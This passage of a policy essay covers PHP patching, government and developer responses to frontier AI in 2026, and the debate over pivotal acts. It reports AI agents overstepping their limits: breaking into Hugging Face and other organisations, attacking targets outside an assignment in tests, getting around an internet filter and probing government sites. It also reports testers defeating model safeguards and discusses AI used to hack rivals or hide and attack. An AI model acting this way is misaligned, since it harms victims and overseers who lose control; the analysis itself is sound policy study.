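The security company Censys scans the internet and counts services that reveal their PHP version. By 26 October, 9.9 million services had moved to a fixed version and 32.4 million were still vulnerable, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. By 30 October, 12.4 million had moved and 29.6 million were still vulnerable, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 19 November, four weeks after the release, more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

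Most of the progress came at the beginning. Owners updated about 4.3 million services on each of the first two full days, then about 350,000 on the first Sunday and roughly 600,000 a day over the rest of that week.

Of about 43 million PHP services that reported their version to Censys, some 24 million, or 56 per cent, ran PHP 8.1 or older, which the project no longer supported. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 per cent of all PHP installations ran unsupported versions, which is too high. That figure probably first described the services still vulnerable on 26 October, because about 23.6 million of those 32.4 million ran unsupported versions. Old versions were bound to be more common in that group because owners of newer versions could update more easily.

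All these counts are uncertain. More than half of PHP services hide their version. Linux distributors often fix an old version without changing its number, so Censys counts some repaired servers as vulnerable. Servers running unsupported versions may also have been repaired, because the PHP developers released fixes for three of those versions, though only as source code that somebody has to build and install.

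On 26 October, about 11 million services on supported versions of PHP had the fix, and another 8.8 million could have installed it as an ordinary update but had not. So 56 per cent of the services that could easily install the fix had done so within five days. On the newest version, PHP 8.5, the share was about 75 per cent.

In an ordinary year, Qualys's customers needed up to four weeks to close 65 per cent of their cases, though the comparison is rough. Organisations can evidently patch much faster than usual when the danger is in the news. Some of the ordinary delay must therefore come from how managers set priorities, although no team can treat every flaw as an emergency.

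Updating is harder for owners of older versions. Moving a website from PHP 7.4, still the most common version, to a supported one can break the site, so the owner needs a programmer and some testing. Some owners have forgotten that their site exists. Others don't know they run PHP because it came inside another product, such as the firewalls that attackers took over. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

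### Protecting servers that nobody updates

Cloudflare gave all its customers, including free ones, rules that block known forms of the attack before it reaches the website, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). This may have been the most useful measure for neglected sites because, like the air filters in Buterin's imagined pandemic, it required nothing from the people it protected. But it covers only sites that already use Cloudflare, and the company had to keep changing the rules as attackers tried new approaches.

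The large Linux distributors had received the patches in advance. A much smaller supplier, a popular volunteer-run repository of ready-made PHP packages, had no updates on the day of the release. Its users had to switch to another supplier or build PHP themselves.

CISA urged everyone to update on 21 October, but it added the flaws to the KEV catalogue only on the 26th and gave American government agencies until the 29th to fix them. That binding deadline was eight days after the patch and twelve after the first attempts that Amazon recorded. A rule that sets a deadline only once attacks have begun will always give attackers a few days. If three of the directive's criteria are enough, CISA could perhaps have started the three-day deadline on the day the patch was released, without waiting for proof of attacks.

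An aligned AI could do much to replace old versions where the owner wants help. It could rewrite a website for a supported version of PHP, compare every page before and after, and make the change overnight, making a job that costs thousands of dollars almost free. Hosting companies could offer this to all their customers at once. On 26 October, among PHP addresses whose version was visible, about 80 per cent at Hetzner, a large German host, and 83 per cent at its competitor Contabo were still vulnerable.

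But many of those customers rent a bare server and control the software themselves. A host that changed it without permission might disrupt the customer's business and, in many countries, break the law. There is a limited precedent from 2021, when an American court let the FBI delete attackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners first. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the attackers in. An aligned AI would need similar permission.

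Legislatures could close much of this gap by letting hosts disconnect a dangerously outdated server after a warning. Owners who still use their sites would have a reason to accept the free upgrade, and nobody would miss most of the other sites. Such a law would not require advanced AI, but cheap AI upgrades would make it much fairer to small businesses.

A patch also protects a server only until somebody finds the next flaw. On 26 October PHP (2026) issued new builds for Windows because of a flaw in a bundled component. On 19 November the project fixed 18 more flaws, so even owners who had updated within hours in October had to update again. Seven of the 18 were critical, although attackers can exploit those seven only on servers with unusual settings. A security company had found one of the seven using AI models.

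## How have governments and developers responded to frontier AI?

Most of the bodies that deal with frontier AI are new. Since 2023, governments have become fairly good at finding out what new models can do, but they have been much slower to use that knowledge to set binding rules for developers.

### Can governments see what new models can do?

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, intentionally or not. The declaration placed no duties on anyone. Britain and the United States also each set up an institute to test models for their governments, which was a more lasting step than the declaration.

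These bodies are now called AISI and CAISI, and neither can demand access to a model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, explains that CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, mainly for hacking, biological and chemical risks. AISI also depends on developers' consent, so the firm is wrong to group Britain with the European Union as having direct oversight. The two institutes published their first joint results from pre-release tests in November 2024, a year after the summit.

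Britain's AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. AISI's work has given the British government an early and detailed view of the danger. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. For two models released six months apart, this took ten minutes of work on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, so developers can improve safeguards when they try.

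AISI later tested what models do without being asked. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29 per cent of simulated runs, against 6 per cent for an older OpenAI model. The Next Web reported this in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. The released version had its safeguards on, so the result does not show that the release was a mistake. But if AISI had thought the release was a mistake, it could only have advised OpenAI to wait.

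Testing a model also differs from monitoring how developers use it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. No government institute had spotted it first, although two had spent years measuring models' ability to carry out such attacks.

### How long does it take to bind a developer?

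The table shows how long it took for proposals to become enforceable duties. The last column counts from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, because many legislators first paid attention to AI then.

| Rule | Proposed | Enforceable from | Months from proposal | Months from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| US order: report large training runs and test results | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 | 14 |
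| California: publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 37 |
| Illinois: no discriminatory AI in hiring | February 2023 | January 2026 | 34 | 37 |
| New York: duties similar to California's | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 49 |
| EU: general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| EU: first high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
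| White House accord | September 2026 | No enforceable duty | – | – |

Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months on most measures. Only the first rule in the table arrived that quickly, and it did not last. President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), put safety and security first among eight principles and called for standardised tests. Biden used a Korean War law to make developers report their largest training runs, which let him create the duty in three months without waiting for Congress. The next president could also revoke the order quickly. President Trump did so on his first day in office, 448 days after Biden signed it, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

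The European Union acted slowly. Its 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, so 44 months is the fairer figure for that row. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the most serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover an agent that a developer is still testing in-house.

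The high-risk rules cover AI for uses such as hiring, lending and running water or electricity supplies. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The delay became law about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. By then the EU had been working on the rules for more than five years.

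California's row slightly understates its delay. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the delay is 23 months if counted from that bill's introduction. New York's legislature passed its bill within about three months, and most of the remaining delay came from the governor's review, later amendments and the time given to companies to prepare. The Illinois law applies to employers rather than developers and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

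Legislatures don't have to start again for every new model, though. Once a rule is in force, officials only have to apply it to each new danger, which might take weeks. So the long delays in the table matter most for the first dangerous systems. A developer that became reckless in 2027 would face three sets of rules that did not exist when ChatGPT came out.

Whether those rules would change a developer's behaviour depends partly on the penalties. The EU can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with less than 11 minutes' revenue for a violation in California. A company might still obey to protect its reputation, or because customers and insurers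 ask about violations.

California requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The first accidents were much less severe than the kind legislators had prepared for, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside both definitions.

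The US federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By autumn 2026 the Labour government had not introduced a bill.

### Who pays to put AI to work on defence?

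Trump signed an order on AI and security on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This was faster than the timing model's invented example, which allowed three months for noticing a danger and deciding what to do. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), officials abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting the heads of AI companies to the signing.

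The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the closest any government has come to ordering its officials to harden the world with AI. Trump gave most of them 30 days to act. CISA was to issue binding directives, one of which became the three-day patching rule for federal agencies. It was also to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share the flaws they found and coordinate repairs.

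Under a second part of Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which new models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order rules out reading this section as requiring developers to obtain a licence or permission. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

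The earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The difference matters for defence because Verizon's median time for a complete repair was 43 days. In 30 days an agency could find many of its flaws, but it would still be installing the patches when the next group of users got the model. With 90 days it could probably have installed the urgent ones.

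#### A clearinghouse without a budget

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after its deadline. A senior official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said that Gold Eagle would stop companies wasting effort by scanning for the same flaws, and that government and industry engineers would sort and fix them. Duplication is a real problem, since Anthropic alone sent maintainers well over a thousand duplicate reports. The White House said at the announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws.

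Nobody in Gold Eagle can order a company to repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run the project from day to day or how it would protect a list of unrepaired flaws. Such a list would be extremely useful to a hostile state. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* also raises the questions of which software would be tested first and whether a company that learned of a flaw through the project could warn its own customers.

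Companies also had a legal reason to be careful about sharing information on threats with the government. A 2015 law gives them some protection from lawsuits when they do, but at Gold Eagle's launch it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Congress had removed the same legal obstacle to sharing well before the deadline for Y2K repairs. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown, but some expected the project to help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because Claude and maintainers often disagree about which flaws are serious.

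The June order includes no new funding. Trump told his budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money to spare for AI that detects flaws. The order assigns a particular department only the cost of publishing it. CISA, which had lost a third of its staff, therefore received several new tasks with no stated budget.

Governments have paid for defensive AI elsewhere, though on a small scale:

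| Programme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, United States, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million in prizes | Systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves |
| Safeguarded AI, Britain, from 2024 | £59 million | AI with mathematical safety guarantees, for uses such as power grids |
| Systemic safety grants, Britain, from 2024 | £8.5 million | Research on protecting society from AI's effects |

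The American challenge was good value. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planted flaws in widely used open-source programs and invited teams to build systems that would find and repair them automatically. In the 2025 final, these systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them. Since repair is now the bottleneck in open-source software, a government could have expected to achieve a great deal by spending ten times as much.

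The US government's first contract for Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine was worth $1.95 billion, about 66 times DARPA's prize money. If the government had taken AI-enabled hacking as seriously as the virus, it would not have asked its officials to look for unspent grants. But Americans weren't dying from the hacking in June 2026, so it would have been hard to persuade Congress to spend on that scale.

### What did developers promise, and what did they do?

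Before any of these laws took effect, the main limits on frontier developers were their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. At a second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and 13 other companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, removing its pledge to pause. It would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic has a reasonable argument that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may end up with the careless company's system. But every developer can make this argument whenever the race is close, which is when a pause would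 matter most. Like the water-plant operators, developers would need someone to enforce a promise to stop.

Then several developers' AI agents did things nobody had authorised. The attack on Hugging Face was the largest case. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Later in the year OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Most of this happened during training or testing, before the models' public release, so rules that apply only from release would not have covered it.

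The companies reacted faster than any legislature could have:

- Within a month of tracing the July attack to its agents, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped hacking tests by outside evaluators and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.
- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with its strongest hacking abilities restricted to a small group.
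- Later that month one of OpenAI's agents got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. Within five days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools.
- OpenAI then shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its instructions, according to a report in the Wall Street Journal.

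The companies gave something up by making these decisions. A two-week pause uses up more than a tenth of a four-month lead if rivals keep training, and a shelved model earns nothing. Developers do sometimes stop, then, although Anthropic's new policy could have been read to mean they never would. But each company decided when to pause, which work to exempt and when it was safe to resume. Both had a strong interest in resuming, and no outsider had the authority to prevent it.

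The US government intervened in some releases. Gold reports that it imposed an export-control ban on Anthropic, later lifted it, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. So it could restrict a frontier developer at short notice without a new law. It acted case by case, and many people in the industry responded by asking for consistent rules. A company that can't predict when officials will intervene has less reason to prepare, and it may also lobby for an exemption.

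### What became of the White House accord?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day Trump told federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

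Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, especially for weapons risks and for models that enter other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the team, and independent board members read both sets of findings. Banks manage many of their risks this way. The arrangement is well suited to preventing failures like the summer's because it covers training as well as release.

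Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, no agency to supervise the companies and no technical standard for the audits. Each company picks its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a developer for most of its income will find it hard to report that training should stop, and a vague standard makes it easier to approve nearly anything.

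The accord had no deadlines for two months, until officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, and set some. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company would hire its auditor a month before there was a minimum standard to audit against. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. If the companies meet these deadlines, outside auditors will be in place about five and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face. That would be a good result for a voluntary scheme, and much faster than any of the laws except Biden's order.

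Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027.

Clayton has taken a firmer position than the accord. MeriTalk reports that he wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and that his group is considering making developers report incidents. He said that a company is responsible if its product hacks somebody, and that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and repair their systems. But requiring reports would take a new law or an existing power that nobody has yet used for this. The president will receive only a proposal on 1 February,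 more than six months after the July attack.

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its main targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law with AI. The task force will coordinate prosecutions and absorb the AI task force that the department announced in January 2026. Prosecutors can do little when an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to, because the main American law against hacking generally requires that a person meant to gain access. Civil lawsuits by the victims might be more effective in such cases.

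Congress has not filled the gap. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She asked how many more warnings lawmakers would need.

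### What have the United States and China agreed?

Yudkowsky's best hope for governments was a Cold War-style response, including a direct line between leaders. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to something like such a line, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each government is to alert the other to serious AI incidents.

The Soviet and American governments had their hotline working ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Xi and Trump agreed on a channel about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, a far smaller scare. In November, though, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before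 release. Sharing those methods could help both countries without revealing much about either one's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human being, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, so each side can later describe it differently. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain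 under human control.

Trump's own position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same week, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He may mean that each country should regulate its own companies. That would rule out most of what the pessimists think necessary, because a common limit on training would need inspectors whom neither country controls.

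The rivalry also continued through the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports warm words but no major breakthrough. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, the restrictions lengthen defenders' head start. But the restrictions also give China a reason to suspect that any American proposal for inspecting data centres is another attempt to keep it behind.

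An alert channel is perhaps a 1 on the 0-to-10 scale that the second section used for monitoring, because a government uses it to report only incidents that it already knows about and is willing to admit. It would not reveal a secret training run. But it might stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack, and that alone would justify building it.

### Did institutions react quickly or too late?

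An optimist can point out that in 2026 nearly everyone reacted within weeks. The White House issued its order two months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI paused within a month of one incident and within days of another, and by the end of September there was an accord and an agreed line to Beijing. Yudkowsky's leading guess in 2021, that governments wouldn't react at all, was wrong.

A pessimist can answer that most of this happened only after the agents had broken into real organisations, although AISI had been measuring their hacking ability for years. A developer could also have ignored the accord, skipped the 30-day preview and told Gold Eagle nothing without breaking any federal rule. The least binding measures are the easiest to agree on, so the speed of their adoption may be a poor guide to how long a binding limit would take.

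These responses support pessimism about the law but optimism about how people behave once they are alarmed. The speed of a response depended mostly on whether someone already had the authority to act. CISA could already give orders to federal agencies, the Commerce Department could restrict exports, and OpenAI could stop its own training, and all three acted within weeks. Where officials first had to obtain a new power over developers, as in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, the response took one to five years.

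This matters less for dangers that cause small accidents first, because legislators can learn from the accidents, as some now are. It matters a great deal if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover. A legislature could prepare for such a failure by creating powers in advance, such as the power to suspend a training run for 30 days while outside experts examine an incident. This power would burden developers little in a year with few incidents. In September 2026, it would have let someone other than OpenAI decide when OpenAI was ready to resume.

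## Does institutional failure justify a pivotal act?

Suppose the pessimists are right, and governments and firms would harden the world too slowly to protect it. A developer with an aligned AI would still need four more premises to justify stopping everyone else by force:

- Somebody can carry out the act and is fit to direct it.
- The act would stop dangerous projects and keep them stopped.
- It would do less harm than waiting.
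- No third course would do better.

Slow institutions make waiting more dangerous, but they don't make a pivotal act more likely to work. In the earlier example of five latecomers, people have a 33 per cent chance of survival if nobody does anything. Suppose a successful act raises this to 90 per cent, and a failed one cuts it to 20 per cent because frightened rivals stop cooperating. The act is then better than doing nothing if it succeeds more than about 19 per cent of the time. But if a third course offers a 60 per cent chance of survival, the act is better than that course only if it succeeds more than about 57 per cent of the time. Evidence that institutions are slow supports only the 33 per cent figure.

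### What does it cost to plan an act?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before he proposed pivotal processes, Critch argued against acting alone. He accepted that if the first group to build safe AGI did nothing about other projects, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he rejected the conclusion that this group should use its AI to hack into its rivals' systems, destroy their hardware or threaten them until they stop.

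Much of the damage, in his view, would come during the years of preparation. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other organisations will not want to work with them. A new employee who voices ordinary doubts starts to look like a traitor. People also change jobs, so rivals hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to build the AI first. If the company does build it, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, and would have less patience for checking that it is aligned at the stage when a mistake would do the most harm.

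This harm can be larger than it looks, because it occurs even if the company never gets to act. If the plan makes the five latecomers hurry, and each one's risk of releasing a fatal system rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the chance of survival falls from 33 to 24 per cent. If the planner has a 30 per cent chance of getting to act, the act must raise the chance of survival from 24 to 54 per cent just to offset the harm. If the planner has only a 10 per cent chance of getting to act, even an act that was certain to save everyone would not make the plan worthwhile. These figures are invented, and a plan that nobody took seriously would do much less harm.

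A commenter whom Critch addresses as John replied that listing the drawbacks of acting alone is not enough, because one must also compare acting alone with acting together. He thinks aiming to act alone makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after rivals have reacted. If that means at least a hundred times more likely, acting together can have at most a 1 per cent chance of success. John may believe this, but he offers little evidence for so low a figure.

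Critch suggests that developers show influential outsiders what their AI can do, so that these people help to bring in regulation. John replies with his main evidence, gain-of-function research, which the world did not ban even though it had both regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He expects AI to be harder to restrict, because people already understand plagues and nobody makes a fortune from gain-of-function work. The events of 2026 partly support both views. After break-ins by AI agents, companies and governments made new commitments within weeks, but most of these were voluntary.

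Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Calling something the United Nations' job doesn't help a worried developer who cannot persuade the United Nations to do it. This reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive lone action is harmful, but thought that defenders of the idea were pessimistic about institutions rather than committing a fallacy. That seems right to me, and it means that much of this dispute is about whether institutions are adequate.

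### Can a developer tell that it is the exception?

Most people accept a general rule against taking drastic action alone. In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a defender of pivotal acts objects that such rules give no guidance in exceptional cases. Someone who relies on the rule that heroism never makes a big difference will get no warning when it does, and in this case may die as a result.

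The defender is right about the rule, but people also have rules like this because they often mistake ordinary situations for exceptions. Suppose a developer's leaders consider acting on 100 occasions, only one of which is a true emergency, and judge each occasion correctly 95 per cent of the time. They will probably recognise the true emergency, but they will also mistake about five of the other occasions for emergencies, so roughly five out of six decisions to act would be mistakes.

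Acting could still be right if the good done in a true emergency is more than about five times the harm done in a false one. The ratio is easily above five if the world loses some chips in a false alarm and avoids human extinction in a true emergency, but it is much less certain if a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

The risk of an unjustified pivotal act also grows with the number of developers able to carry one out, because the most easily alarmed developer decides for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one acts without cause.

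A more modest position is that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a careful developer that unexpectedly finds itself able to perform one should consider it. This avoids some of Critch's objections, and rivals would have less to fear from such a developer in the years before it gained that ability. But its staff would have to make an extremely dangerous decision in a hurry, having deliberately avoided planning for it.

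### The inadequate actor

A frontier developer belongs to the same society as the hospitals and ministries that pessimists criticise. Its directors answer to investors, and its safety researchers may know things they can't credibly prove to the board. Like the water-plant operator, it would bear the risk of an action that benefits everyone, because its leaders could face prison or a military attack for carrying out a pivotal act. The pessimists' theory of why hospitals leave their software unpatched therefore also predicts that most developers would do nothing or use their AI for something more profitable.

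Pessimists can reply that hardening requires thousands of hospitals to behave well, while a pivotal act requires only one developer to do so. An unusual founder might build an unusually good organisation. But the first company to build a powerful AI will have got there by being fast and well funded, which doesn't show that it is careful.

Yudkowsky takes this problem seriously. In 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like, he wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He complained that no existing project was close to being worth joining. This table's middle column summarises what he calls adequate, and the last column applies that standard to a pivotal act.

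| Dimension | What counts as adequate | Why an act would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | A director who panicked could turn the AI to another use |
| Research closure | Staff accept secrecy and share ideas only with colleagues who need them | Leaked methods would create new rivals |
| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort | A thief could remove the safeguards |
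| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put not destroying humanity ahead of whatever else seems good to them | Nobody could easily overrule them afterwards |
| Alignment mindset | An expert who can devise new safety measures leads the technical work and has the authority to insist on them | One technical mistake could affect the whole world |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of anyone else | The developer needs time to test the AI and prepare |

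A developer needs to be adequate on all six of these dimensions. Yudkowsky says that if a project with strict secrecy merges with a laxer one, the combined project is lax. If a developer had an independent 80 per cent chance of being adequate on each dimension, it would have only a 26 per cent chance of being adequate on all six. The true figure could be higher because the chances are linked: a careful board would probably also pay for good security.

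Assuming that the AI is aligned removes part of the technical problem, but its operators still have to know which tasks they can safely give it. Yudkowsky expects the designers of the first such system to be barely able to run it safely, even with constant supervision. Today's developers seem to fall short of that standard. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work in the July attack, and those agents were much weaker than a system that could disable every rival.

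No developer seems to have a two-year lead either. MIRI researchers estimate that if every American company stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A developer could seek a government's protection to make up for its weaknesses. Yudkowsky rates military-grade security as better than adequate, but he doubts that a project could get it without coming under commanders he wouldn't trust. A company might fail to keep its code from foreign spies if it stays private, but accepting government protection might mean losing control of the pivotal act to the kind of institution it was trying to bypass.

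Yudkowsky expects that after the developer has stopped its rivals, whoever controls the first system will keep watching other projects and hold a veto over every powerful use of AI. He worries that these people could permanently waste most of the future's value, for example by denying civil rights to digital minds. So even if they began by preventing a disaster, they would end up doing much of the work of a world government, though nobody had chosen them for it.

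### Would states treat it as an attack?

One commenter asked Critch's critics what the successful team would do after melting the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy and could rebuild the chip factories, so the team would need an AI that could defeat every army. The commenter thought such an AI would not be much easier to build safely than a fully aligned one. This undermines a main attraction of pivotal acts, that they are supposed to need only a limited and therefore safer AI.

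John agreed that something would also have to prevent people from making new GPUs. He suggested AI-written propaganda, or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, though he did not claim either was realistic. The commenter expected engineers to design chips that the machines would not recognise as GPUs.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a developer whose AI improves too gradually to build such machines. The developer would have to hack into rival projects and then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. According to the post, this could fail or escalate into nuclear war. A government that controlled the AI would be more likely to try, but the risk of nuclear war would also be greater.

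A state might even fight before the act began. If its spies learn that a rival will soon be able to disable its data centres, it has to consider whether the same AI could disable its nuclear forces. It must then choose between waiting and attacking while it still can. A developer could reassure the state by explaining exactly what the AI will and won't do, but the explanation would also help the state resist.

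The same post argues that waiting is dangerous even if every new AI obeys its operators, because someone could tell an aligned AI to hide, improve itself and attack before others do. If each system's controller has a 1 per cent chance of trying this in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five systems and 63 per cent with 100. According to the post, people could survive for a while with a handful of systems under a few governments, much as they have so far with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely.

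One reader objected that if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must also be feasible, because winning means being able to stop everyone else. The writer answered that an act can be feasible and still be very bloody. Decent people would then hesitate, and the worst person with a capable AI would be the most likely to move first. This gives a careful developer some reason to act early, but it also gives the rest of us a reason to doubt the motives of anyone who does.

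### Third courses

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and now seeks an agreement between major governments to stop progress towards AI smarter than people, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public reaction to ChatGPT had made serious regulation more likely.

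The change was a decision about MIRI's priorities, not a sign that the pessimists had given up on pivotal acts. Yudkowsky had already said that he did not advocate burning GPUs. MIRI also doubts that anyone will have an aligned AI in time, so its strategy is weak evidence of what it would recommend to somebody who did.

Researchers at the institute have drafted the agreement in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would monitor training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those that use more than 10²⁴, slightly less than some well-known models had already used by 2025. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost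 about $500,000.

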